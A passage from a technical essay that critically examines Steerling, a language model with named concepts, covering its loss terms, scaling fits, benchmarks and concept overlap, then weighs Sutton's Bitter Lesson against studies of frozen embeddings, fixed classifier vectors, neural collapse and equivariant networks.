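Each possible output token y has a vector W_y, and its score is the dot product h·W_y. The score therefore splits into the same three parts as h. Suppose h is (3, 1) and W_y is (1, 2), so the score is 5. If k̂ is (2, 0) and û is (0.5, 0.5), then ε is (0.5, 0.5). The known part contributes 2 to the score, the unknown part 1.5 and the residual 1.5. The known part's contribution splits further into one contribution from each named concept.

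Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses.

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activities kᵢ with Atlas's labels. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines its values for the hidden tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept. Values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.84.
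- The reconstruction loss trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that the labels list.
- The independence loss penalises correlations between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts do not duplicate the named ones.

Madsen and colleagues also try to prevent leakage. Early in pretraining, the model always uses the labelled concepts in place of its own values for kᵢ, so training on the prediction loss can't cause it to encode extra information in those values. By the end of pretraining, it uses the labelled concepts half the time. The researchers phase them out completely during a shorter second stage, called mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model. From then on, training on the prediction loss can again cause leakage.

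The paper emphasises that the three parts add up to exactly h, but that alone is a weak guarantee. Since ε is defined as the remainder, the sum would be exact even if every concept vector were random. The value of the split depends on how small the residual ε is and what the other two parts contain. Training randomly drops some of ε to keep it small.

### What the names cost

Madsen and colleagues compared diffusion models and autoregressive models, which predict the next token, with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. For each type, they estimated how the best achievable loss L falls with compute C, as L ∝ C^α. They also fitted a curve that levels off at the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

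| Model | Exponent α | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Given these exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce loss by 34% for the autoregressive models without concepts and by 38% for those with them. For the diffusion models, the reductions would be 31% and 39%. The researchers conclude that naming concepts has a small, fixed effect on the exponents and no growing penalty.

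The data support the claim that the penalty does not grow over this range. But models with concepts probably improve faster mainly because the smallest ones start at a disadvantage. The library is the same size for every model, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling. The researchers also attribute the steeper slope to this. Whether a penalty remains in very large models depends on the loss floors, whose intervals overlap in both pairs. The best model size for a given amount of compute also changed. In the autoregressive models, its exponent rose from 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) to 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698), so models with concepts should devote a larger share of any extra compute to parameters.

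The curve fitted to small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, a much larger model. The actual loss was 2.72, which is reasonably close but higher than predicted.

The 4% figure applies only to a library of this size, because each named concept needs one vector to detect it and another to represent it. Steerling's vectors seem to have about 4,000 numbers each, judging by the reported memory savings from compressing the vectors for unnamed concepts. Each named concept therefore adds about 8,000 parameters. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, and a million named ones would need about as many parameters as all of Steerling.

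The table compares Steerling with other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It shows average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, and on six benchmarks after it.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
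| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 11% below the other models' average, which matches the paper's description of it as within about 10%. After instruction tuning, the gap is 26%. Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 in the first column comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where it scored 44.4 and LLaMA2 scored 13.1. Without GSM8K, LLaMA2 would be slightly ahead.

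These comparisons show that a model with a named layer can be useful relative to its training compute. They do not isolate how much naming the concepts reduces performance, because the other models also differ in data, design and compute. An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module would be a much better comparison.

### How much of the model has a name?

The main measure of how far Steerling relies on its concepts is concept contribution. It is the sum of the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts to a token's score, divided by the total absolute contribution of all parts. In the example above, it would be (2 + 1.5)/5, or 70%. After mid-training, Steerling averaged 88%.

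That 88% includes the contribution of about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three for every named one, so it does not measure how much of the prediction the 33,732 named concepts explain. Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −8 and the residual 1, the measure gives 95%, although the residual supplies a third of the final score of 3.

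The residual seems hard to remove. Leaving it out would raise concept contribution to 100% by definition, but when the researchers tried this, the model lost so much ability that they kept the residual. One likely reason is that Steerling builds all its unnamed vectors from 256 shared ones to save memory. The unknown part can therefore span only 256 of roughly 4,000 dimensions, so it cannot reproduce most of what the named concepts miss.

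The concept loss is also hard to interpret. Steerling's was 0.002, averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, judging by Atlas's output on new text, a model that gave every concept the same small probability in every chunk would have a loss of about 0.0023. A loss rounded to 0.002 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model detects concepts.

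The vectors Kᵢ provide more convincing evidence. For a sample of named concepts, a language model rated how well the tokens most promoted by each concept's vector fit its name. The average was 3.73 out of 5 after pretraining, although no loss up to that point had specified which tokens should go with which concept. This measure and the other three improved with more compute for both types of model. None of the four directly tests for leakage, that is, whether the activity of a concept such as "sports" also predicts something else, such as the sex of the people in the text.

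Even if its named concepts worked perfectly, the concept module would explain only the last step of the model's computation, because it comes after all of the transformer's ordinary layers, which are trained as in any other model. It might show that "French cooking" raised the score of "butter", but not how the earlier layers identified French cooking as the topic. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they do not claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

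### Overlap between named concepts

The paper says the concept module avoids superposition by construction because each concept has its own learned vector. But 33,732 named vectors can't each have their own dimension in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, so many of them must overlap.

The module gives each named concept its own number, kᵢ, so nobody has to search for the concepts after training. But the model has to compute those numbers from h, where overlapping concepts can still interfere with one another. Overlap also affects the output. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that topic, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because those tokens' vectors pointed partly in the opposite direction. They had to change the method so that it lowers only the scores of tokens that a concept promotes.

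Knowing each concept's vector in advance was not enough to control the model either. To steer Steerling towards a concept, the researchers added the concept's vector to the representation in several of the transformer's layers. After pretraining, steering made the concept appear more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but it also made the text much less fluent. The combined score was 1.02 out of 2, compared with 1.16 for prompting. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers steered towards them.

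They concluded that the model had never encountered an added concept vector during training and had not learned to respond to one. They therefore added concept vectors during mid-training and rewarded the model for activating the corresponding concept and producing words associated with it. The combined score rose to 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before mid-training.

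## Which parts of a network can be fixed without loss?

Guide Labs chose the names of Steerling's concepts in advance, but training determined nearly everything else in the model. Other researchers have fixed unnamed parts, such as the vectors for tokens or classes, or how a network responds when its input shifts or rotates. Their experiments test a well-known claim that building human knowledge into AI systems is not worthwhile in the long run.

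### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) uses the history of AI to argue that building in knowledge of a subject helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use far more computation. He names two such methods, search and learning. Researchers build in knowledge because they tend to work as if they will always have the amount of computation they have now, although computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades.

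The essay gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering structure, and lists space, objects and symmetries among the things to leave out.

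The last item is hard to reconcile with the last example. Sutton says that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, which are symmetries that people built in. There is also reason to expect a true symmetry to keep helping. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network that respects the symmetry starts from a smaller set of possible functions, so training has fewer to rule out.

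Sutton says that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but tend to in practice. His argument is therefore weaker against a fixed part that takes little effort to design and doesn't stop the rest of the network from growing. It is also only about performance, so it doesn't rule out accepting a less capable model in exchange for a readable one.

### Frozen vectors at the input

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), Bochkov drew each token as a small black-and-white picture of its characters and used principal component analysis to turn the picture into a vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors stayed frozen while the rest of the language model trained. Bochkov compared these models with others of the same design that had ordinary trainable embeddings. The models had 200–500 million parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens.

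The training loss fell almost identically with frozen and trainable embeddings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, a model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% and its trainable counterpart scored 11.37%. Bochkov suggests that trainable embeddings suffer from interference because they have to both distinguish between tokens and place similar ones together.

The scores can't support that explanation. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and both models scored below that. A score of 11% suggests a problem with how the model answered, or how the test parsed its answers, more than a lack of knowledge. Two other frozen models, which used Mistral Nemo's vocabulary, scored between 4% and 16% on the 20 subjects Bochkov lists separately, mostly below the trainable model.

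Bochkov has since run better comparisons with an even simpler code, the token's number written in binary. Sixteen binary digits can distinguish 65,536 tokens, and repeating them 64 times fills 1,024 coordinates. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), models with this code reached a perplexity of 2.36, against 2.44 for models with a learned table. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Each figure averages three training runs, which varied by nearly 5%, so the gap is too small to show that either kind of model is better.

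A larger test favoured the learned embedding table. For *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), Bochkov trained five models with 1.7–1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Four used variants of the binary code. The results table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Learned table | Four fixed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a passage (HellaSwag) | 57.8 | 51.4–53.3 |
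| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 66.0 | 60.7–64.4 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 72.7 | 70.5–71.5 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.7 | 42.3–44.5 |

Each model had only one training run, but the gap on HellaSwag is more than twice the spread among the four fixed codes. After 48 billion tokens, about half the training, the learned model had already reached 54.2% on that test, ahead of every fixed-code model. Size alone doesn't explain the gap. One fixed-code model had an extra layer, which used about two-thirds of the parameters saved by removing the table, and it scored only 52.9%.

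### Why a meaningless code can be enough

The fixed-code models learned to use language, although nothing in a token's number indicates what the token means. They could do this because a later layer can rebuild the missing embedding table. For example, if a token has the code 0101, a ReLU neuron with weights −1, 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 for that code and 0 for every other four-bit code. The neuron's outgoing weights can then hold the vector that training would otherwise have stored in the table. With one such neuron for each token, a network can turn any binary code that keeps tokens distinct into any set of embeddings.

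The same construction works for the pictures of characters, because Bochkov rescaled their vectors to length 1. A vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other vector of that length, so a neuron with a high enough threshold can respond to that vector alone.

This shows what a network could learn, but not how easily it could learn it. The larger models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, so no layer could give every token its own neuron. The binary codes also overlap heavily. Two random 16-digit codes typically have a cosine of about 0.5, so when the first layer learns something about one token, its response to many unrelated tokens changes too. A learned table avoids this because training can change one row without changing the others.

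In Bochkov's 2025 experiments, the model still learned when random black-and-white pixels replaced the pictures of characters, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. This also suggests that giving tokens distinct vectors is not enough for fast learning. With pictures of characters, tokens with similar spellings get similar vectors, which may have helped, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

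### Fixed vectors at the output

The last layer of an image classifier usually scores each class with its own vector, as a language model does with tokens. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) replaced the learned class vectors with fixed ones at right angles to one another. They trained the other layers as usual, along with a bias for each class and a single number that scaled all the scores.

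| Network and images | Learned | Fixed | Share of parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 12% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 53% |

A network's class vectors can be assigned arbitrarily and then fixed, because the earlier layers can learn to send pictures of cats towards whichever vector the designer has assigned to cats. Even in ShuffleNet, where the class vectors made up more than half of the parameters, fixing them lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

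This did not work for language. Hoffer and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, to predict the next word from a vocabulary of about 33,000. Freezing both the input embeddings and the output vectors at random values gave poor results. Frozen vectors from word2vec, the software that introduced skip-gram, did much better, but their perplexity of 81.2 was still worse than the 74.1 of a fully learned model.

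Hoffer and colleagues suspect that the output vectors need to reflect how words are related. A picture in ImageNet has one correct label, but "a cup of" could continue with "tea" or "coffee". If these two words have similar vectors, the network can raise both scores by moving its representation in one direction. The experiment froze the input and the output together, so it can't show which caused the loss. Bochkov's models all kept a trainable output layer, which may be one reason they still worked with arbitrary codes at the input.

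### The shape that classifiers reach anyway

One reason fixed class vectors work for images is that training tends to produce nearly the same arrangement by itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven sets of images and continued after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

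- the representations of all the images in a class moved towards a single point, the class average;
- the class averages, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart;
- the learned class vectors lined up with these averages;
- the network came to choose whichever class had the nearest average.

The resulting shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With C classes, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(C − 1). No arrangement can spread all the vectors further apart. For C vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is C plus the sum of the cosines over all C(C − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C − 1).

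The class vectors that Hoffer and colleagues fixed at right angles to one another are equivalent to a simplex. Subtracting the average class vector from each one turns them into a simplex and shifts every class's score by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

Several researchers have therefore fixed a simplex from the start. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), this reduced ResNet18's memory use by more than 20% without harming its performance on new images. In *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021), Pernici, Bruni and colleagues also placed classes at the corners of a cube without losing accuracy. A cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, compared with d + 1 for a simplex, so a ten-dimensional cube has enough corners for 1,000 classes. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural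 Networks* (2024) extends the simplex constraint to late hidden layers and reports no harm to training.

Other results are less favourable. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) compared learned class vectors with a simplex in a fixed position and with a simplex that they rotated at each training step to lie as close as possible to the current class averages. The table shows median test accuracy over five runs.

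| Images and network | Learned | Fixed simplex | Turning simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet result mainly reflects faster training, since the network with learned vectors was probably still improving. Markou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same training method reached 65.5% after more training. In the last row, runs with the fixed simplex ranged from 56.9% to 90.5%, so some evidently failed to train properly. Letting the simplex rotate recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the last three rows. For these networks, the designer could safely choose the angles between the class vectors but not their coordinates.

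Training does not always find the simplex when some classes have far fewer examples than others. The vectors of the rare classes can merge, which makes those classes hard to tell apart. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) proposes using a fixed simplex so that the vectors cannot merge.

However, a simplex cannot suit a language model's vocabulary. A simplex for C classes needs C − 1 dimensions, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes that language models have far more tokens than dimensions. Tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and many contexts allow more than one next token.

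### Building in a symmetry

A designer can also fix how a network's output changes when its input changes. Convolution does this for shifts by applying the same small set of weights at every position. For example, subtracting each value from the next in the pixel row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the result becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A network with separate weights for each position would have to learn to detect the edge in each place.

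This property is equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

so that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. Networks that predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule can have this property for rotations. If the whole molecule turns by 90 degrees, the forces should turn with it. One simple way to guarantee this is to calculate the force on atom i as

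Fᵢ = Σⱼ φ(|xᵢ − xⱼ|)(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the position of atom i and φ is a function that the network learns. Rotating the molecule leaves the distances unchanged and rotates the arrows between atoms, so the forces rotate too. The designer has fixed the form of the calculation, and training determines how strongly atoms attract or repel each other at each distance.

The alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses this method. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its designers found no benefit from an equivariant architecture. This only partly supports Sutton's view, because the designers still built knowledge of rotations into the training data instead of the architecture.

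### Does the advantage survive more compute?

Test loss often falls with training compute C roughly as F/Cᵞ. If built-in knowledge eventually holds a model back, as Sutton expects, it should lower the exponent γ. If it only gives the model a head start, it should lower F and leave γ unchanged.

Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space, over a thousandfold range of compute. Each network had to predict where 3–10 falling and colliding simulated objects would be a moment later. The scaling exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, too close to distinguish given the uncertainty. The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget.

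According to the fitted formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. But Brehmer and colleagues measured compute by counting arithmetic operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. Much of the equivariant model's advantage could therefore disappear on present hardware. The equivariant model also did much better when they limited the amount of training data instead, but data augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary model could train on the data for thousands of passes.

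Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger effect. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples of molecules to predict energies and forces. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Network | How it handles geometry | γ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
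| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed rotating quantities | 0.403 | 60% |

The gap therefore grew with both compute and training time in hours. Penalizing the ordinary network for inconsistent predictions on rotated copies did not improve its exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh disagree with Sutton and conclude that designers should not rely on a model to learn symmetries on its own.

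Symmetry can't be the whole explanation. The three constrained networks all take rotations into account, but their exponents differ far more from one another than EGNN's does from the ordinary network's. Within eSEN, more detailed quantities also gave a better exponent. Much of the benefit seems to come from how much detail a network can capture about the arrangement of atoms. The ordinary network was not a transformer, because transformers were unstable on this task, and each model had to fit on a single graphics chip. The two studies are good evidence that a true symmetry need not become a handicap over the ranges tested, but their results differ on whether its advantage grows.

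### Format, symmetry and content

Most of these cases support a distinction between fixing a code's format or symmetry and fixing its semantic content. A binary code or a simplex assigns each item a position without describing it, so the network can still learn the item's meaning during training. If a hand-written semantic vector describes an item wrongly or incompletely, the rest of the network has to compensate.

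Fixing only the format sometimes reduces accuracy. Bochkov's binary codes did so in the larger models, and the fixed position of the simplex did so on CIFAR-100. In Hoffer and colleagues' language model, frozen vectors with semantic content did better than frozen vectors without it. This shows that a language model can use fixed content, but that content came from training on text, so the result doesn't show that people could have written it.

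Brehmer and colleagues' experiment includes a clearer exception. They built the rule that each object moves as a rigid body into both of their models, including the supposedly unconstrained one, and early tests showed that this improved predictions substantially. Sutton lists objects among the things to leave out, but the rule did no harm because every object in the simulation was rigid.

The distinction is also inadequate for symmetries, which can remove information that later layers cannot recover. A network that gives the same answer for a digit at every rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. For forces between atoms, rotational symmetry is exact, so building it in excludes only wrong answers. Words that a thesaurus lists as synonyms are seldom exactly equivalent.
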